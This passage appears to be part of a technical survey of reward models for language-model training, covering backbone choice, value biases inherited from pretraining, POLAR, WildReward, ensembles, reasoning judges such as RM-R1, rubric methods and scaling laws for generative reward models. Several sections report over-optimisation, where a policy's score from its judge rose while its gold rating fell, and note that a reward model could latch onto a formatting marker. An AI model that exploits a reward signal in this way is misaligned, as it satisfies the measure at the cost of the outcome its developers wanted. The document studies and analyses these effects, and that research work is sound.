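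*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* found that choosing a good starting model, or backbone, improved performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. It also found that language models' scores on existing benchmarks are strongly related to how well they work as backbones, and that combining a few benchmarks improved the selection further. Developers can use these scores to draw up a shortlist before training anything. The best backbone depends on the task. In *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models that handle both images and text, Qwen backbones generally did better on tests with images and InternVL backbones on tests of text. Going from 2B to 8B parameters within the InternVL3 family made only a marginal difference.

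### Values inherited from pretraining

Benchmark averages can hide differences in which answers reward models score highly. Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, were used to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

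Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this pattern holds generally. They had ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The words came from a dictionary, validated by psychologists, of agency words such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

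When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers would usually call a medium effect. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

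The difference was already present in the language models. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to these words, both in the instruction-trained versions and in the raw pretrained ones. To search the whole vocabulary for differences, they gave each word the score

½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 40%, the score is 0.47. The first factor is there to suppress words that neither model would ever write. A word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger log ratio than "Freedom", but it scores almost zero. "Freedom" came out at the Llama end of the list and "Love" near the Gemma end. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1B to 70B parameters,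 and the gap mostly grew with size.

The public reward models differ in many ways besides their backbones, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and the Bradley-Terry loss for both. They trained on either Skywork's roughly 77,000 pairs or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another public collection. On Skywork's pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early, then stopped changing about a third of the way through training. The source of the pairs mattered little, but larger datasets narrowed the gap further, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to offset most of the difference between Llama and Gemma.

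A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma one, and this preference was more persistent. Its gap with Llama remained after training on 106,000 pairs, and training on Skywork's pairs did not narrow the gap at all.

A likely reason is that preference pairs rarely bear on such questions. If hardly any pairs involve weighing freedom against friendship, a reward model can rank either higher and fit the labels equally well, so training leaves the backbone's original tendency in place. More pairs would then help only if they involved these values, and a collection dominated by coding and requests for information might add little. Nobody has published a test of this on the models trained on Skywork's 26 million pairs, though the models are public and the test needs no further training.

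The practical importance is less certain. Christian and colleagues describe consequences for how policies behave, but their evidence is the ranking of high-scoring words, and they trained no policy on these rewards. Scoring one-word answers is also an unusual use of a reward model, though they cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several words. Comparing policies trained with their matched Llama and Gemma reward models would give stronger evidence of the practical effects.

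### POLAR: learning to tell policies apart

WorldPM's first training stage used forum votes, and its second fine-tuned the model on annotated pairs. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, proposed a first stage that needs no votes or other preference data. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model.

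The idea comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward / β). Rearranging the formula expresses any reward as β times the log ratio between two policies, plus a constant for each prompt. A reward function therefore describes the difference between a developer's current policy and the desired one. Dou and colleagues reasoned that a model good at detecting differences between policies could later be adapted to any desired policy.

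Training data come from a pool of 184 language models and checkpoints. A program takes the opening of a document, up to 1,024 tokens long, and picks two models at random. The first writes two continuations, A1 and A2, and the second writes one, B1. A small share of the data uses instructions and answers in place of document openings. The reward model reads the opening, a reference text and a candidate text, and outputs one score. The loss is

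loss = −log sigmoid(r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B1))

where the first text in each bracket is the reference. This is still the Bradley-Terry loss. What has changed is the label, which now records who wrote a text and costs only the computation needed to generate it. The 7B version trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of such text.

Fine-tuning then adds human judgement. For each of about 150,000 prompts, annotators ranked three answers. The best becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst:

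loss = −log sigmoid(r(best, second) − r(best, worst))

The finished model needs a reference answer for every prompt it scores, which makes its scores unusually sensitive to form. One example of this in the paper uses a prompt with the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" and a one-sentence reference giving the correct answer, three.

| Candidate answer | POLAR-7B score |
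|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.7 |
| Correct, in slightly different words | −1.3 |
| Correct, after spelling out the word | −6.5 |
| Same sentence as the reference, but with "2" | −9.5 |

The scores rank the answers correctly, but the correct answer that shows its working scores closer to the wrong answer than to the reference. A policy trained on these scores would learn to imitate the reference's style as well as its content.

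For the scaling law, Dou and colleagues trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters and measured the loss on new examples of the pretraining task:

loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

loss = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342)

where N is the number of parameters and C the training compute. The fits are close, with an R² of 0.99 for both. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 2.9% and ten times the compute lowers it by 7.6%. The law also describes how well POLAR tells language models apart, which is not the same as predicting preferences. The 1.8B and 7B versions predicted human preferences about equally well.

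On a preference test built from RMB, POLAR-7B reached 81.0% on science and technology questions, where the best earlier reward model reached 54.8%. The overall difference is much smaller, with POLAR-1.8B averaging 74.0% and Skywork's first 27B model 72.4%. References explain some of POLAR's performance, since scoring each candidate only by its similarity to the reference, with one of OpenAI's text-comparison models, gave 65.5% without any training on preferences.

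The gains in policy training are more impressive. A Llama-3.1-8B policy averaged 47.4 on 20 benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 49.6 after training with WorldPM's 72B model and 56.3 after training with POLAR-7B. However, the training with POLAR used references from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Dou and colleagues also gave the references to the other reward models, but these had not been trained to use them and performed better without them.

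Their ablation separates the ingredients better. It uses a different policy, InternLM3-8B, and gives the average on the same 20 benchmarks:

| Reward model used for training | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary preference training | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Reference answers added | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

References add between one and two points, and pretraining adds about three more at 1.8B and a little over two at 7B. All three versions used the same human rankings and fine-tuning settings, so the comparison is good evidence that pretraining helps.

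Dou and colleagues did not give the ordinary reward models a compute budget comparable to POLAR's. Pretraining the 7B POLAR model took 912 GPUs for about 175 hours, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning took about eight. The same compute could have been used to train the backbone further on ordinary language modelling, or to relabel public preference pairs. POLAR would have to beat those alternatives before a developer could call it the better use of compute.

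The claim that POLAR uses fewer labels also needs correcting. A table in the paper lists about 40 million labelled samples for Skywork's 8B model and 150,000 for POLAR. But the experiments used the first-generation Skywork model, which was trained on 80,000 pairs, rather than the Skywork models trained on 26 million.

### WildReward: learning from users' reactions

Chatbot users constantly react to the answers they get, and those reactions cost nothing to collect. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

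Most messages say little about the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. Peng and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort each follow-up message into one of five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, no clear signal, engagement with the answer, and explicit satisfaction. It chose "no clear signal" whenever it lacked strong evidence. Two further steps corrected its verdicts:

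- If a user was positive about an answer and a neutral message on a similar topic came within two turns, the pipeline counted the neutral one as positive too. This added about 12,300 positive examples.
- If a user complained because the language model had rightly refused a harmful request, the pipeline corrected the label. This changed only 572 examples.

Dropping the remaining neutral cases left 186,000 examples, each with one answer and a rating from 1 to 4. There are no pairs, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry set-up does not apply. Peng and colleagues used ordinal regression, which turns the rating into three yes-or-no questions. Is it above 1, above 2, above 3? The loss adds up the cross-entropy for the three, and the score is

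score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike squared error, the loss does not require the step from rejection to correction to be as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction. The score has a fixed meaning on the rating scale, so developers can compare it across prompts.

The 8B WildReward model and one of Skywork's have the same type of backbone, Qwen3-8B, which makes for a useful comparison that the paper does not draw:

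| Benchmark | WildReward, 186,000 ratings | Skywork, 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench, easiest setting | 83.5 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench, hardest setting | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| PPE Preference | 62.5 | 70.6 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 73.4 |

WildReward trails Skywork's model by seven or eight points on almost every test but nearly matches it when the worse answer has the better style. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, which trains the model to discount style. Their claim that WildReward surpasses much larger 70B models holds only on some tests, since INF-ORM, the 70B model, scores higher on RewardBench, PPE Preference and JudgeBench.

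WildReward was also much better than reward models trained on pairs at predicting, across different prompts, whether WildChat users would react well or badly to an answer. The test favours WildReward, since the 948 examples came from the same collection and labelling pipeline as its training data. The published comparisons are with models that had different backbones and training data, so they cannot show how much ordinal regression itself contributed.

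Without the corrections to 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, the 4B model's accuracy on harmful requests, where it should prefer the refusal, fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. That many random errors would hardly matter, but these were all in the same direction, on a subject with few other examples.

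The number of users also mattered. Peng and colleagues compared pairs of equally sized datasets, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other. At every size they tested, the dataset with more users produced the better reward model. Large preference datasets rarely include a count of the people who supplied the labels, though that count may deserve as much attention as the number of pairs.

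### Batch size and number of passes

Liu and colleagues ran their early experiments with batches of 256 pairs and their final ones with batches of 10,240. With 26 million pairs, one pass at the larger size takes about 2,500 updates to the model instead of about 100,000. The final setup used about 35% less training compute and reached the same scores. The learning rate and its schedule changed at the same time, so the saving can't be attributed to batch size alone.

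Dou and colleagues found that the best batch size for POLAR's pretraining task grew with roughly the square root of the amount of data and hardly at all with model size. By their formula, the best batch size would be about 21 times as large for a dataset 325 times as large, which is the ratio between Skywork's final set and its seed set. Preference training may differ, but small batches at this scale probably waste time.

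Extra passes over the same preference pairs seem to be a poor substitute for new pairs. Among Malik and colleagues' reward models, the one trained for three passes over the Tulu pairs scored lower on RewardBench 2 than another with the same backbone and pairs. Christian and colleagues trained for two passes over Skywork's pairs, but the value gap between Llama and Gemma stopped narrowing before the end of the first pass.

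### Regularising the hidden states

Preference training can damage a backbone's general knowledge of language, because it trains the model only to score responses. One remedy is to keep the part of the model that predicts words and add a loss term that penalises the model for losing this ability. The hidden states then have to stay useful for generating text as well as scoring it.

In their role-play experiments, Fang and colleagues used a text-prediction term as a regulariser, which added about four points of accuracy on their small datasets. At larger scale the evidence is indirect. A public 2B Gemma model from the GRM series, which uses this kind of regularisation, averages 65.8 on the seven benchmarks. Skywork's 2B Gemma model, trained with the plain loss on 26 million pairs, averages 74.0. More and better data evidently helped more than the regulariser, but the comparison doesn't show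 whether combining the two would do better still.

Regularisation may also preserve biases that a developer would rather remove. GRM models built on Llama and Gemma still differed strikingly on agency and communion after training on more than 630,000 pairs, far more than the plain models needed to move closer together. Christian and colleagues suspect that the regulariser is the cause but did not test it separately. Training matched models on the same pairs, with and without the regulariser, would show whether it preserves a backbone's biases along with its knowledge.

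### Ensembles and weight averaging

Ensembling means training several reward models and combining their scores. Weight averaging combines their parameters instead, which produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Both methods are meant to cancel errors that differ from one model to the next.

How much they can help depends on how far the models share their errors. If k models have errors of equal variance v, and any two of them have correlation c, the average of their scores has an error variance of

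v × (c + (1 − c) / k)

With five models and a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 16%, and even an unlimited number of models could not reduce it by more than 20%.

Liu and colleagues' tests of filters show the same limit. Their two earlier Skywork models learned from the same pairs. When a filter required both models to agree, people accepted 71% of the labels it kept, compared with 72% for the larger model alone. Combining the Stage 1 model with the human-verified model, which had learned from different labels, worked better than using either alone. These filters combined the models' votes instead of averaging their scores, but shared errors should limit averaging too.

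More preference data reduces the random differences between models, so averaging reward models trained with the same recipe should help less at 26 million pairs than at 80,000. Errors that come from the backbone would remain in every model. An ensemble can dilute these errors by mixing backbones, but weight averaging only works if the models share an architecture and start from the same parameters.

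### Refreshing pairs with the current policy's answers

As a policy improves, its answers drift away from those in any fixed dataset. Developers can respond by generating new preference pairs from the current policy.

Peng and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on a Llama-3.1-8B policy, with WildReward picking the best and worst of several answers to each prompt. All the answers came from the starting policy in the offline version, while in the online version the policy wrote new ones as training went on. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 58.6 offline and to 62.6 online. Online training with ArmoRM in place of WildReward reached 60.4, which is still higher than offline training with WildReward.

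The online version also chose from eight answers per prompt, while the offline version chose from four. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst answers is about 38% wider with eight, which gives a clearer training signal. This wider gap may explain some of the four-point difference.

WildReward stayed fixed throughout. Updating the reward model as well, as Anthropic did in 2022, takes more work because someone has to label the new answers. Users' reactions could reduce that work, because a deployed policy receives them on its latest answers.

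## Do reward models that write out their reasoning change the picture?

Writing out reasoning makes reward models better at judging mathematics and code, and it may let them train on far fewer preference pairs. A reasoning model trained on 5,000 pairs beat Skywork's scalar model, which was trained on 26 million pairs and used the same 8B backbone, on RM-Bench and came within two points of it on RewardBench. But each judgement takes several times as much computation, and Skywork's best scalar model outscored the specialised generative models of 2025 on every test they shared. In the largest experiment on training policies with generative reward models, the more accurate reasoning models usually produced worse policies than models that gave only a verdict.

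### From a preference pair to a written verdict

The simplest generative reward model, or judge, reads both answers and writes only a letter, A or B. Developers train it to predict the annotator's choice:

loss = −log P(correct letter)

If the judge puts all its probability on the two letters, this is the Bradley-Terry loss, with d as the log-odds of the correct letter. But d no longer has to be the difference between two answers' scores, so the judge can represent circular preferences.

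A reasoning judge writes an explanation before its verdict. Ordinary preference pairs contain no explanations to imitate, but reinforcement learning can do without them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, sampled seven judgements of each pair and gave each a reward of +1 if the verdict matched the label and −1 if it did not. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each judgement with the others for the same pair:

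advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes judgements with a positive advantage more likely, including the reasoning that led to the verdict.

Suppose six of the seven judgements choose A. If the label is A, those six each have an advantage of 0.41 and the seventh has −2.45. If the label is B, the signs reverse. A label that contradicts the judge therefore has the same size of effect as one that agrees with it, whereas under Bradley-Terry it can have twenty times the effect. If all seven judgements agree, every advantage is zero and the label has no effect. This should make the judge less sensitive to mislabelled pairs, although Chen and colleagues did not test that. The same property makes the judge slow to correct a mistake it makes every time.

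A Bradley-Terry model learns what share of annotators prefer A, but a judge that writes out its reasoning gets the most reward by always choosing the majority's answer. The share of its sampled verdicts that favor A is therefore a poor estimate of how many people prefer A.

### RM-R1

Chen and colleagues trained on about 72,000 pairs, most of them from Skywork's set of 80,000. They first removed about 30% of that set, mainly pairs on mathematics and coding, because the rejected answer contained a chat-formatting marker that the chosen answer lacked. A reward model could learn to spot the marker and ignore the content, so earlier results based on all 80,000 pairs may understate how much a reward model can learn from good pairs on those subjects.

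RM-R1's instructions tell the model to classify each request as chat or reasoning. For chat, the model writes weighted criteria and compares the answers against them. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution.

RM-R1's training began with distillation, in which it imitated stronger models' explanations for about 8,700 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first explanations, but about a quarter of them disagreed with the label. For those pairs, OpenAI's o3 received the label and wrote a corrected explanation. Where the label was wrong, this risked teaching RM-R1 a persuasive argument for the worse answer. RM-R1 then trained with reinforcement learning on the other 64,000 pairs.

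Most of the gain on RewardBench came from reinforcement learning. A 32B Qwen2.5 model scored 85.8 before training and 89.5 after reinforcement learning alone. Adding the instructions on criteria and task type raised the score to 90.8, and distillation raised it to 91.4.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same 32B model on the same pairs to give only the verdict. This version averaged 77.4 on three benchmarks, compared with 81.2 for RM-R1. Reasoning added 7.1 points on RMB, 3.7 on RM-Bench and only 0.5 on RewardBench. This is the best evidence in the study that reasoning itself helps, since both versions used the same base model and data.

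The table compares RM-R1 at three sizes with two scalar models, using Chen and colleagues' figures. They skipped the distillation stage for the reasoning backbones, which had already been trained on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 7B, ordinary backbone | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1, 14B, ordinary backbone | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
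| RM-R1, 32B, ordinary backbone | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1, 7B, reasoning backbone | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| RM-R1, 14B, reasoning backbone | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| RM-R1, 32B, reasoning backbone | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| First Skywork model, 8B, scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| INF-ORM, 70B, scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |

At 7B, both versions of RM-R1 score below the 8B scalar model. They roughly match or exceed it at 14B and clearly outperform it at 32B. Chen and colleagues report that larger models also gain more from the training and call this a scaling law, but their trend line is based on three model sizes.

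The paper's headline advantage of "up to 4.9%" is a relative improvement over GPT-4o. The lead over INF-ORM is 2.7 points, but it may be only 1.2, because Liu and colleagues measured INF-ORM at 75.4 on RM-Bench instead of 70.9.

RM-R1's explanations make its verdicts easier to inspect, but they can contain mistakes. In one example from the paper, the prompt is a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A 14B judge trained without distillation gave the most weight to relevance and chose a bare list of eleven symptoms. RM-R1 gave the most weight to accuracy and chose a shorter list with explanations, partly because the longer one included vision loss, which is actually a recognised complication of the disease. The training rewards a correct verdict whether or not the reasons for it are true.

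### Judging the same pair many times

DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B model from DeepSeek, writes its own principles for judging answers to a request, critiques the answers against them and scores each one. RM-R1 uses its extra computation to write one long judgement comparing the two answers, while DeepSeek-GRM can write several shorter judgements and combine their results with the help of another model, MetaRM.

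Chen and colleagues list DeepSeek-GRM at 86.0 on RewardBench, while Liu and colleagues list it at 88.5. The difference probably comes from repeated sampling. MetaRM raised the 88.5 to 90.4, and it also raised the model's scores by 1.9 points on PPE Preference, 2.8 on PPE Correctness and 1.3 on RMB.

Like ensembling, repeated sampling cannot remove shared errors. The 70B version of J1, another generative reward model from 2025, scored 72.9 on PPE Correctness with one judgement and 73.7 with a majority vote of 32. If every judgement had an independent 72.9% chance of being right, the vote would be right more than 99% of the time, so J1 evidently repeats most of its mistakes across samples.

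Longer reasoning is the other way to use more computation. Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 14B RM-R1 model with limits of 512 to 8,192 tokens per judgement, and the average score rose with the limit.

### Scalar and generative models on the same tests

Skywork's 2025 models compare well with the generative reward models of the same year. These are Liu and colleagues' figures:

| Benchmark | RM-R1, 32B | DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, with MetaRM | J1, 70B | Skywork, Qwen3 8B | Skywork, Llama 8B |
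|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 90.4 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| PPE Preference | n/a | 67.2 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | n/a | 63.2 | 72.9 | 75.1 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 69.8 | 70.3 | n/a | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 83.9 | n/a | 82.7 | 82.6 | 92.8 |

The Llama model leads on every test in the table. The Qwen3 model is also ahead on most, but scores slightly below RM-R1 and J1 on RM-Bench.

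This compares two whole training recipes, and the scalar one used far more data. RM-R1 was trained on about 72,000 pairs, so Skywork's first generation of models, trained on 80,000, is a closer match. On RM-Bench, the 32B RM-R1 model with a reasoning backbone scored 91.8 in mathematics and 74.1 in coding, compared with 54.7 and 53.2 for the first 27B Skywork model. The differences on chat and safety were under five points. RM-R1 had an advantage in mathematics and coding because its backbone was trained to solve such problems, and the flawed pairs in Skywork's set may have hurt the scalar model on these two subjects in particular. Training a scalar model on the cleaned RM-R1 pairs with the same backbone would have separated these effects, but Chen and colleagues did not do this.

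General-purpose reasoning models compare better with Skywork's reward models than the specialised judges do. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, averaged 86.2, compared with 83.4 for Skywork's best 8B model. In the table, the category average weights the four subjects equally, as Liu and colleagues do, while the last column weights all 350 pairs equally.

| Judge | Knowledge, 154 pairs | Reasoning, 98 | Mathematics, 56 | Coding, 42 | Category average | All pairs |
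|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 56.6 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 | 80.9 |
| Skywork 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| Skywork 8B, flipped pairs added | 79.9 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 81.7 |

o3-mini's lead comes entirely from reasoning and coding. Both scalar models beat it on knowledge and narrowly on mathematics. Because coding has only 42 pairs, the overall lead depends on the weighting, and the version with flipped pairs gets three more of the 350 right than o3-mini does.

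More reasoning effort helps when a judge can work out the answer. Raising o3-mini's effort setting from low to high added 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but fewer than five on knowledge, where thinking longer cannot supply a missing fact. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since o3-mini's release in early 2025, and stronger models may also know more, so these scores are a poor guide to how scalar models compare with today's best judges.

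### What does a judgement cost?

By a rough estimate, a 32B reasoning judge might need about six times as much computation as an 8B scalar model to judge two answers. This assumes a 200-token prompt, two 500-token answers, and work per token in proportion to the model's size. The scalar model processes 1,400 tokens to score both answers, while the judge reads 1,200 and might write 1,000. If the judge writes 8,192 tokens, which is RM-R1's limit, it needs about 27 times as much computation as the scalar model. With 32 judgements of 1,000 tokens each, it needs about 95 times as much. Writing is also slower than reading because the model has to produce the tokens one after another.

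Chen and colleagues point out that during reinforcement learning, the judge can assess one batch of answers while the policy writes the next. If the two steps take similar amounts of time, training hardly slows down, but the developer still has to pay for the extra computation.

Judges that compare answers in pairs also need many comparisons to rank a group. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. Picking one answer at random and comparing the others only with it takes 15, but the results then depend on which answer was picked.

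### Can written criteria replace preference pairs?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. Experts can write good rubrics, but this is expensive. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) instead derives rubrics from ordinary preference pairs, by measuring whether each rubric moves a judge towards the preferred answer.

They began with 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For each pair, a language model wrote 16 rubrics, each with a short explanation and a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The same model then judged the pair with and without each rubric. Its margin is

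m = log P(preferred answer) − log P(other answer)

A rubric counts as helpful if the margin is positive and higher than without the rubric, and as misleading if the margin is negative and lower than without it. Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 60% without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 45% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the margin shrinks but stays positive.

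Kawabata and Sugawara kept the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair of answers. They trained one model with DPO to write rubrics like the helpful ones, and a second with GRPO to judge the answers and predict whether the rubric would help. If the second model classifies a rubric as misleading, the system judges the answers without one.

The ability to reject a rubric matters because a bad one can make a judge less accurate than having none. On 300 difficult RM-Bench pairs, a Qwen3-8B judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with good rubrics and 49.3% with bad ones. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the other, so some of this difference comes from the definition of a good rubric.

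With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5 across four benchmarks, compared with 74.7 for a reasoning judge trained on the same 5,000 pairs without rubrics. With an older 8B Tulu model, the averages were 58.3 and 55.0. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgement, but it stayed about two points ahead on RewardBench when the judge without rubrics used the same amount of compute through repeated sampling. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, also rose from 19.0% to 25.0% for the Tulu policy and from 38.2% to 40.9% for the Qwen policy.

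C2's Qwen model and one of Skywork's scalar models both start from Qwen3-8B. The paper does not compare them, but two of its benchmarks allow it:

| Use of Qwen3-8B | Preference pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without further training | None | 89.1 | 80.1 |
| Reasoning judge | 5,000 | 89.8 | 81.3 |
| C2 | 5,000 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
| Skywork scalar model | 26 million | 93.7 | 82.6 |

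Without any training as a judge, Qwen3-8B comes within five points of the scalar model on RewardBench and within three on RM-Bench. On these tests, then, Qwen3-8B can already work out in writing much of what a scalar model learns from the 26 million pairs. But many questions in both benchmarks have a clearly better answer. Kawabata and Sugawara did not test C2 on PPE Preference, where human taste matters more and earlier generative models trailed Skywork's models by wide margins.

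Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, go further and do not train the judge at all. They give a large language model a "meta-rubric", a text that explains how to write criteria, which ones to put first and which failures to treat as unacceptable. For each pair, the judge lists the important differences between the answers and writes weighted criteria based on them. It then compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 if the first is much worse to +2 if it is much better. The overall verdict is the weighted average:

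s = sum of (weight × comparison) / sum of weights

The judge might choose to compare the two replies to the nervous presenter on warmth (weight 3), practical advice (weight 2) and brevity (weight 1). If the warm reply scores +2, 0 and −1 on these, it wins by a weighted average of 5/6, or about 0.83. A program separately checks requirements such as word counts.

Developers use preference pairs only to refine the meta-rubric. To refine the general version, a language model proposes adding, deleting or changing criteria, and the search keeps the edits that best predict human choices on about 2,000 labelled pairs. Developers then adapt the rubric to particular subjects by studying the judge's errors on preference data. Jia and colleagues report that the system outperforms strong open scalar models and trained generative judges on RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference.

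Both methods work with a few thousand pairs, but this does not prove that rubrics reduce the number needed. C2 and the judge it beat learned from the same 5,000 pairs, so the experiment shows that rubrics improve results from a fixed dataset. Researchers would need to test several dataset sizes to find out how many more ordinary pairs would match C2's improvement. In Open Rubric System, the judge that scored the edits has 235 billion parameters, and its developer may have already trained it on a great deal of preference data, which a team using the judge would not have to collect.

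### Do more accurate judges train better policies?

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used judges of different sizes to train policies in creative writing. The gold evaluator was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit to pick the one with more votes, without writing out its reasoning. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 21,800 story pairs, and the smaller judges learned from these labels.

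The judges had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Each size came in an answer-only version, trained to predict the verdict, and a reasoning version, trained with GRPO. The reasoning version agreed more often with the gold evaluator at every size.

The researchers used online DPO to train policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, training skipped the pair. Otherwise, the preferred story became the chosen answer for the next update. Every ten steps, the researchers saved the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts, which gave about 47 snapshots per run.

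To rate the snapshots, the gold evaluator compared their stories in pairs. Raychev and colleagues then gave each snapshot i a rating R(i) that best explained the results under the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i beats j) = sigmoid((R(i) − R(j)) / 173.7)

They fixed one reference rating at zero. The constant, 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, puts the ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. For each run, they reported the highest rating and the average of the five highest.

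The table shows how much higher the five-snapshot average was with an answer-only judge than with a reasoning judge. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead, Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4B | 4B | 141 | 93 to 189 |
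| 4B | 8B | 25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4B | 14B | 193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8B | 4B | 243 | 189 to 343 |

The less accurate answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. Training the judge for longer could also make the policy worse. A 4B reasoning judge that agreed with the gold evaluator 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

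Over-optimisation is part of the explanation. In one run with a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating according to that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. On average, policies lost 130 points between their peak and the end of training with reasoning judges, and 60 with answer-only judges. The judges had learned from stories written by people, and the policy's stories became less and less like those. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning may have become less reliable as the stories changed, because it was not checked during GRPO training, but they did not test this.

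The gold evaluator may also have favoured the answer-only judges, because it was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from an even split. A high gold rating also did not guarantee varied writing. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot had the same opening line. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, so the result does not establish that writing out reasoning caused the harm.

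### What the scaling laws measure

Raychev and colleagues summarised the 16 runs with a formula that lets the two kinds of judge have different slopes. For each kind, it amounts to

Elo = constant + a × log₂(policy size) + b × log₂(judge size)

where a and b are the gains from doubling each size. For the five-snapshot average, the fitted values are:

| Doubling | Answer-only judges | Reasoning judges |
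|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 176 | 119 |
| Judge size | 136 | 116 |

With a 176-point lead, the gold evaluator would pick the larger policy's story about 73% of the time, and with a 116-point lead, 66% of the time. Judges larger than the policy could still help. With a 4B policy, the 14B answer-only judge gave the best result of all five sizes.

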